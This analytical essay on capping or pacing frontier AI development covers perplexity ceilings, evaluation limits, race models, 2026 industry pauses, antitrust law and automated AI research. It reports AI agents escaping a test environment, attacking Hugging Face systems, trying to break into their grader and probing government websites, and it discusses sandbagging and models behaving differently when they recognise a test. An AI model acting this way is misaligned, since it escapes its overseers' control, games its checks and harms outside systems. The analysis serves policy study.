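In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated what share of progress the measure misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on text and code published after the models' training data ended, then fitted a linear formula to predict a model's index score from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (52%) would have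 continued under a cap.

Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies, and the cap itself might change it. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and chips into post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic worries about this. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, since a model trained on badly designed rewards may learn to chase the reward and neglect the task. Still, a cap that halved the speed of progress would be a substantial restraint, even though it would not limit how capable AI could eventually become.

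The second weakness is that people don't care about predicting code for its own sake. This objection is years old. A commenter on *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, a forum discussion, repeated the complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a better score does not even guarantee more correct predictions. Suppose one model favours the right token 80% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.8 in those cases and 0.2 in the rest. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. A second model favours the right token 90% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.999 in those cases and 0.001 in the rest. Its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is worse because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes. This problem matters more for close comparisons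 between two models than for Pachocki's broad trend.

The third difficulty is comparing models from different companies. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a loss of 0.76 per token, the second has a loss of 0.95. Dividing by the number of bytes instead removes the discrepancy, because the passage has the same number of bytes for both models. The choice of text is harder to settle, because companies train on different material. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that readers can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, since each company used its own data and units.

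This problem looks solvable. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already run one of its base models on OpenAI's test set, splitting the text the same way OpenAI does, and reported a result of 0.819. Ivanov's result barely changed when he replaced code with web pages or other material. This also weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's recent gains come only from more training on code.

Nobody knows the floor, the lowest error score that any model could reach. If the floor is 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.60, the same step removes 38%. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. A regulator who lowered the limit in equal steps might therefore unintentionally permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

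### Gaming the score

A company that faced a limit on log-perplexity would want a model that scores badly on that measure but still works well in practice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it assigns Z zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

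A company would not need to go that far. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, enough to make a model at 0.76 look like one at 0.86. Auditors would catch this by looking at which tokens the model got wrong. They would have more trouble if the company changed its training objective or added data that worsened the score, since it might have honest reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back.

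Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, although they think other ways of slowing AI would work better. They believe outsiders would notice flagrant cheating and could then tighten the standard. They worry more about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds and could apply them all at once if it is lifted or one company breaks it.

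### Tests of specific abilities

Tests measure the danger most directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a test of whether a model could help with a biological attack. Testers ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how many succeed. The difference is the model's "uplift". If 10% succeeded without the model and 35% with it, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. But with only 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7.5 to 42.5 points, so testers could not tell whether the model had crossed a limit of 20 points.

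Most tests are cheaper and easier than this. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that an easy test is reassuring only while models fail it. A model that cannot answer questions about pathogens is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through making one. Once it can answer them, the test is of little use, because guiding an amateur through the work is much harder than answering questions. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passes, developers should assume that it may have the dangerous ability, even though success in a controlled setting does not prove it.

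By 2026 testers were running short of tasks that were hard enough. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains, companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities, and so its risks, do not exceed some level. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result sets a minimum for its ability but not a maximum. One suggested remedy is to test models on problems that nobody has solved.

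Even a hard test gives too low a result if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that at the start of 2026 a model in a basic agent program would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and a leading agent would score 87%. The basic agent uses no specially optimised tools or prompts and no extra inference compute, according to Apollo Research's summary of the paper. A tester who used only the basic agent would miss much of what a determined user could get a model to do.

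A model's test score also depends on how much the tester spends on running it. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, early reasoning models typically improved from roughly 20% to 80% when given about a hundred times more inference compute. A government laboratory with a small budget could easily report the lower score for a model that would reach the higher one in the hands of a wealthy attacker.

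Further training can widen the gap between a model's measured and potential capability more than better prompts can. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before it had shipped any reasoning model. Testers that month could not have seen how much reinforcement learning would later add. In o3, which had pretraining of about the same quality, it added 22 points on Kaplan's index.

### Models that recognise a test

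A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. As models improve, they get better at noticing made-up data or obstacles that seem too convenient. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this depends partly on what the model believes the test is for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

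So the tests could still rank models, but they misjudged how often each one would misbehave. A ranking is enough to choose which of two models to release, but checking whether a model is below a ceiling requires knowing its actual level, which the tests could overestimate or underestimate. The same doubt applies to one of Anthropic's more encouraging results. According to IT之家, the company's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of tests makes this improvement harder to interpret.

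OpenAI's comparison concerned conduct, but a worse problem for a ceiling would be models deliberately failing tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. One defence is to train the model further on the skill, since a model that is hiding an ability should improve suspiciously quickly. Log-perplexity is probably harder for a model to fake, because testers calculate it from the raw model's predictions instead of asking the model to perform a task.

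### Abilities nobody tested for

Tests cannot cover a danger that nobody has imagined. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He writes that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without surpassing people at everything, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the systems are. He adds that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that the next expected jump will bring.

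The record so far is less bleak than that suggests, because people foresaw at least one danger well before it arrived. Karnofsky's December 2024 list of dangerous abilities includes a dramatic acceleration in finding or exploiting new software flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview showed this ability 16 months later. People could not predict which model would have it.

Steady improvement can look sudden. If an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must work, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 97% it succeeds in 54%, and at 99% in 82%. A tester who recorded only finished exploits would see a leap and miss the gradual improvement in each step. Developers can therefore get some warning by testing the parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole, provided they know which task to break down.

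### What uncertainty costs

A regulator who relies on tests has to keep the ceiling C below the danger level D by at least m, the largest amount by which the tests might understate a model's ability:

C ≤ D − m

Suppose danger begins at 160 on the capability index and models become useful enough at 145. These two numbers are invented, but the margins of error can be based on real data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The true value could therefore be 4.4 points above the estimate, and allowing for that error lowers the limit on measured scores to 155.6. Post-training could then add more capability. If it adds 10 points, as it roughly did between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the limit falls to 145.6, which leaves almost none of the useful range. If it adds 22 points, as between GPT-4o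 and o3, the limit falls to 133.6, well below the useful level.

| Allowance for error | Highest safe limit | Useful range left above 145 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 15 points |
| Statistical error of 4.4 points | 155.6 | 10.6 points |
| The same, plus 10 points from later post-training | 145.6 | 0.6 points |
| The same, plus 22 points from later post-training | 133.6 | None |

The frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate, so keeping the 14.4-point margin in the third row means giving up about ten months of progress. The statistical error can go either way and will rarely be at its worst at the same time as the other errors. But later post-training almost always adds ability, so a regulator cannot expect its effect to cancel out.

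METR's measure can require an even wider margin. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval reported by Lee runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. If a treaty banned models that could complete 24-hour tasks, regulators facing that much error could approve only models with an estimate below about 4.4 hours. GPT-5, at 3 hours, would pass. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would fail, though both are probably under the 24-hour limit. METR can measure weaker models more precisely, so this example exaggerates the margin they would need. It does show how much more capability a regulator could safely permit just by commissioning harder tasks.

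A limit on log-perplexity would need a margin that grows with time. If the best models at the limit scored 145 today and kept gaining 6.9 points a year from post-training, as in Ivanov's sample, they would reach 160 in a little over two years. Regulators would have to tighten the limit before then or add a second limit based on tests. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

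Outside auditors matter because a company that tests its own model gains from a low result. If the rule subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the limit, and the auditors set that margin, a developer could get a higher limit by helping them find out what its model can do.

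## Why competitors and investors push past a limit

A company can know where a ceiling lies and still go past it because it expects a rival to do so first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this fear, in which teams that all want to avoid a disaster still take large risks.

### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects whether the AI is safe. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

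A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows the other's, and e is 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. The weaker team can then cut its own safety to 0.19, score 0.41 and win. That gives it a 19% chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the weaker team can catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster. The stronger team then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

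In general, when capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the two best teams and e is the enmity between teams. A closer race is more dangerous. If the weaker team in the original example had a capability of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 90%. Less enmity makes the race safer. Halving e in the original example would let the stronger team keep its safety level at 0.6.

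The result changes if no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level s is µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. The table shows the average chance of disaster when µ is 1.

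| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, with one exception. Extra teams can lower the risk if µ is high, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

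More surprisingly, teams that know more take greater risks. The leading AI companies publish their test scores and outside groups rank them, so they are close to the case in which everyone knows everything. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, so companies may need openness to stop racing even though it may be harmful while they race.

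The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single prize and a single moment of victory, whereas real companies sell one AI system after another and can lose customers over a bad one. The model also does not let the teams agree that nobody will finish, which a ceiling would require.

### Whether each would stop if the others did

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and defects only for fear of cooperating alone.

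Carlsmith imagines two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between the ones the two countries would shape.

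We can model this as a game in which extinction is worth 0, a world that your country shapes is worth 1, and the in-between world is worth 0.5. We also assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Value to you if a world shaped by the rival is worth 0.5 | Value to you if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
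| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

In the middle column, each side does best to rush if its rival rushes and hold back if its rival holds back, so the game is a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to hold back too. In the right-hand column, rushing is always better, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The physical danger is the same in both columns, and only the hostility differs. That difference determines whether the two sides need only reassurance or someone who can punish cheating.

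Beliefs about the danger matter as much. A player who put the risk from rushing at 5% would rush whatever the other player did. Carlsmith warns that such a player may not even want an agreement, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both players would sign one.

Several leaders of AI companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if the others did. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg dissented. The companies' actions that year are better evidence than these statements.

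### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it.

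OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research, and that new monitoring increased the compute needed for the inference it covered by about 20%. The business publication PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with its competitor Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

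In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. It was the second such pause in three months, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses gave the company time for safeguards but did not set a ceiling on capability.

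On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

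Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, a gap that small is the most dangerous. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Anthropic probably gave up more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had likely given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

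Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, accepts that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

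Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a reaction that compared Google's progress with Amodei's appeal for government limits. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can release finished models while slowing the training of the next ones, and Anthropic was releasing models too. Still, Google announced no delay to match either company's.

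Rivals have adopted the easier forms of each other's restraint. When Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under that arrangement, the most capable models would keep improving inside the companies.

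### What investors are paying for

Investors have put a great deal of money into continued growth. Anthropic began trading on 19 November after the largest stock-market listing on record, which raised $81 billion. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

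Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It has described its potential market as worth $30 trillion. Under a ceiling at today's level, the company could still sell good products and run them in its data centres, but it would struggle to justify that figure without much stronger models.

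Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, though the private investors OpenAI was seeking also expect a return.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced its delay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the delay. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier. At most, the rise suggests that shareholders will tolerate a six-week delay. They might react very differently to a halt with no end date.

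### Antitrust law, secrecy and distrust

US law makes it risky for competitors to agree to stop, even if they all want to. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI could count as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research but covers such a pact only in part.

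AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. It also reports that Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any frontier company that has a concern.

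Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. It covers technical details such as the signatures of known threats. The statement would probably protect companies that warn each other about a dangerous behaviour in their models, but it does not settle whether they may agree to limit how capable those models become.

There is little other guidance. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May 2026. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged pact to slow development. In *The Buist lawsuit*, an analysis that ChatGPT wrote for Hetzscholdt (2026) identifies proof of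 harm to consumers as the weak point of the case.

Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, cites the precedent of Volkswagen and BMW, which the European Commission fined €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. AI companies could reply that the carmakers agreed to make their products less safe for the public, while an AI agreement would make products safer. But in both cases competitors promise not to outdo one another technically, which worries regulators. A law imposing the same ceiling on every company would avoid this problem because the companies would not need an agreement.

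Even a lawful agreement would need some trust, because each company keeps its training plans secret and none can easily tell whether another has stopped. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. The promise is reasonable in a stag hunt, where each player does best to cooperate if the others do, but it achieves nothing until the players can check on each other. Embedded evaluators are a first attempt to solve this problem inside companies, and treaties face it too.

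### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, not just AI that far exceeds people. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai.

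The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
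- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The Accord sets no capability level at which a company must stop, no limit on pace and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

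The Accord gives no company a reason to think its rivals will stop at any particular point. On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled products designed to let AI act more persistently and independently. The Accord may well improve testing, and boards that receive independent reports will find it harder to claim ignorance. Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

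### Rivalry between states

American companies that agreed to stop would still have Chinese competitors. Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down together, keep their export controls on advanced chips, and seek a safety agreement with China. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six weeks are about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a delay of a year or two would use up all of it.

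His plan therefore depends on either export controls or the Chinese government slowing Chinese developers down. Export controls may make the government less likely to do so. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his appeal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi Jinping called the appeal a "Cold War playbook".

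Trump also refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration had already rejected international regulation in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. If both presidents think winning is what matters, their countries are in the right-hand column of the table above, where each does better by rushing.

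The leading country is especially hard to persuade to accept a fixed ceiling, because its rival can catch up while it waits. The best counterargument is that the lead may be worth less than it seems. In Carlsmith's example, the winner of the race still faces a 50% chance of extinction, and a country that took that risk seriously could accept parity at a safe level. Carlsmith adds that both sides will defect if each assumes the other will. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around Xi's state visit in September.

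### A race to the top

Amodei thinks competition does not have to make AI less safe. He has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads others to adopt it. For example, he writes that Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

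The spread of outside evaluators supports him. Anthropic committed to using them on 12 September, OpenAI followed, and 17 days later the Accord included a weaker version of the commitment for all six signatories. Nobody has copied Anthropic's delay in the same way, perhaps because delaying hurts a company far more than letting evaluators in.

Amodei admits the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, so rivals who match them are still unsafe, and they reach dangerous levels sooner because Anthropic pushed the frontier forward. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can lead by example from second place. A company that acted on this could set itself a ceiling slightly below the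 frontier and give up little of its influence.

### Whether the race is inevitable

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, though many people treat the race as if it were. His reason is that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is. History gives him some support, since scientists and governments have held back from technologies before.

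In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Researchers respected the pause until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. They relaxed these rules as they learned more. This conditional ceiling worked, but the full pause lasted well under a year, few laboratories could do the work, most of those relied on public funding, and hardly anyone had yet invested in the technology.

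Biological weapons show how badly restraint can fail. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who might have uncovered it.

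Governments had more success phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, although the chemicals were profitable. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

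One defector can also act without a government's help. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice did not spread. A single defector could do more damage in AI, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

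These cases refute the claim that people never give up a technology they could build. They are less reassuring about AI, which combines several of the features that made restraint difficult: it is extremely profitable, rivals see it as a source of military power, and training leaves no trace in the atmosphere. No one has shown that developers will inevitably push past a limit, or that companies and states would give up something this valuable for long.

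### Whether limits protect the leaders

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want limits in order to keep others out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and then "close the club behind them".

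The suspicion has a basis because, as AI Central points out, a company that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release also influences whether a competitor's model passes. The companies calling for restraint were also benefiting from the race. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, argues that Clark and Amodei are sincere in their warnings. Before Anthropic had a share price to protect, Clark was already warning about systems that their makers do not fully understand. Still, someone can honestly fear a technology and prefer rules that happen to suit their company. Bad faith would not reduce the danger either, since agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of Amodei's motives.

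The charge that leading developers support limits to protect their lead fits some limits better than others. A fixed ceiling protects a lead poorly, because the leader has to wait while competitors catch up and then sell a product no better than theirs. A limit on the speed of improvement is more useful to the leader, because competitors who improve at the same maximum rate stay behind. Costly licences and audits protect large companies most, because small ones can't spread the expense over as many customers. Exempting developers far below the frontier would remove much of that burden, but it would not help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

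Governments could also take the decision about where to set the limit away from the companies. Karpf wants it out of Amodei's hands even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan would then depend on the regulator, and that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce that danger, but they would slow decisions in a field where companies lead one another by months.

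## How AI that does AI research could carry systems past a limit

AI companies lead one another by months, partly because people need months to build a better model. If AI did more of that work, each new model could arrive sooner than the last, and even a ceiling set with a comfortable margin could fail before anyone had time to check it. The 14.4-point safety margin in the earlier example would last about ten months at the recent rate of progress, but about five if that rate doubled.

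AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor, and people call it "full" when no human takes part. The partial version has begun. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic".

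### How the loop works

Researchers improve training mostly by trial and error. Someone has an idea, writes the code, tests it on a small model and compares the result with the old method. If the idea helps, the team tries it on larger models and then uses it in the next frontier training run.

AI can now do much of this. According to Mint, Joe Spisak of Reflection AI, a company building open-weight frontier models, says a frontier system can increasingly take a rough idea, design an experiment, run it on a toy model and produce a plan for using the idea at scale.

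In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, then an independent researcher and now at Anthropic, gave an AI agent the job of improving a program he had spent months on. The program trained a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and Karpathy had cut the training time to just over two hours on eight chips. In a week, the agent cut it to 1 hour 39 minutes, an 18% improvement, without his help. Its changes were ordinary, such as better starting values for the training run, but Karpathy had missed them.

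That agent was improving a model much weaker than itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve came closer to a self-improvement loop in May 2025, when it found better ways to multiply matrices that sped up the training of Gemini, the company's main language model, by 1%. One such gain hardly matters, but a hundred would compound to make training 2.7 times as fast.

AI progress becomes self-reinforcing when a new model is better at research than the one that helped build it. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, divide AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. AI is improving quickly at software engineering. There is less evidence on taste, but in one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount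 of time. People still chose the problem and how to score it.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

The speed of a fully automated loop depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than new improvements become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought set out the standard model of this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In its simplest form it has one equation:

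S ∝ Rʳ

S is the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability a given set of chips can produce, and R is the total research done so far. The returns parameter r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles (earlier, r stood for yearly improvement). Under the model's assumptions, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and research goes twice as fast.

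If r is 1, each doubling of S needs twice as much research as the one before, but the researchers are also twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

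| r | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 15.5 years | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 4.9 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2 years | 3.1 years |
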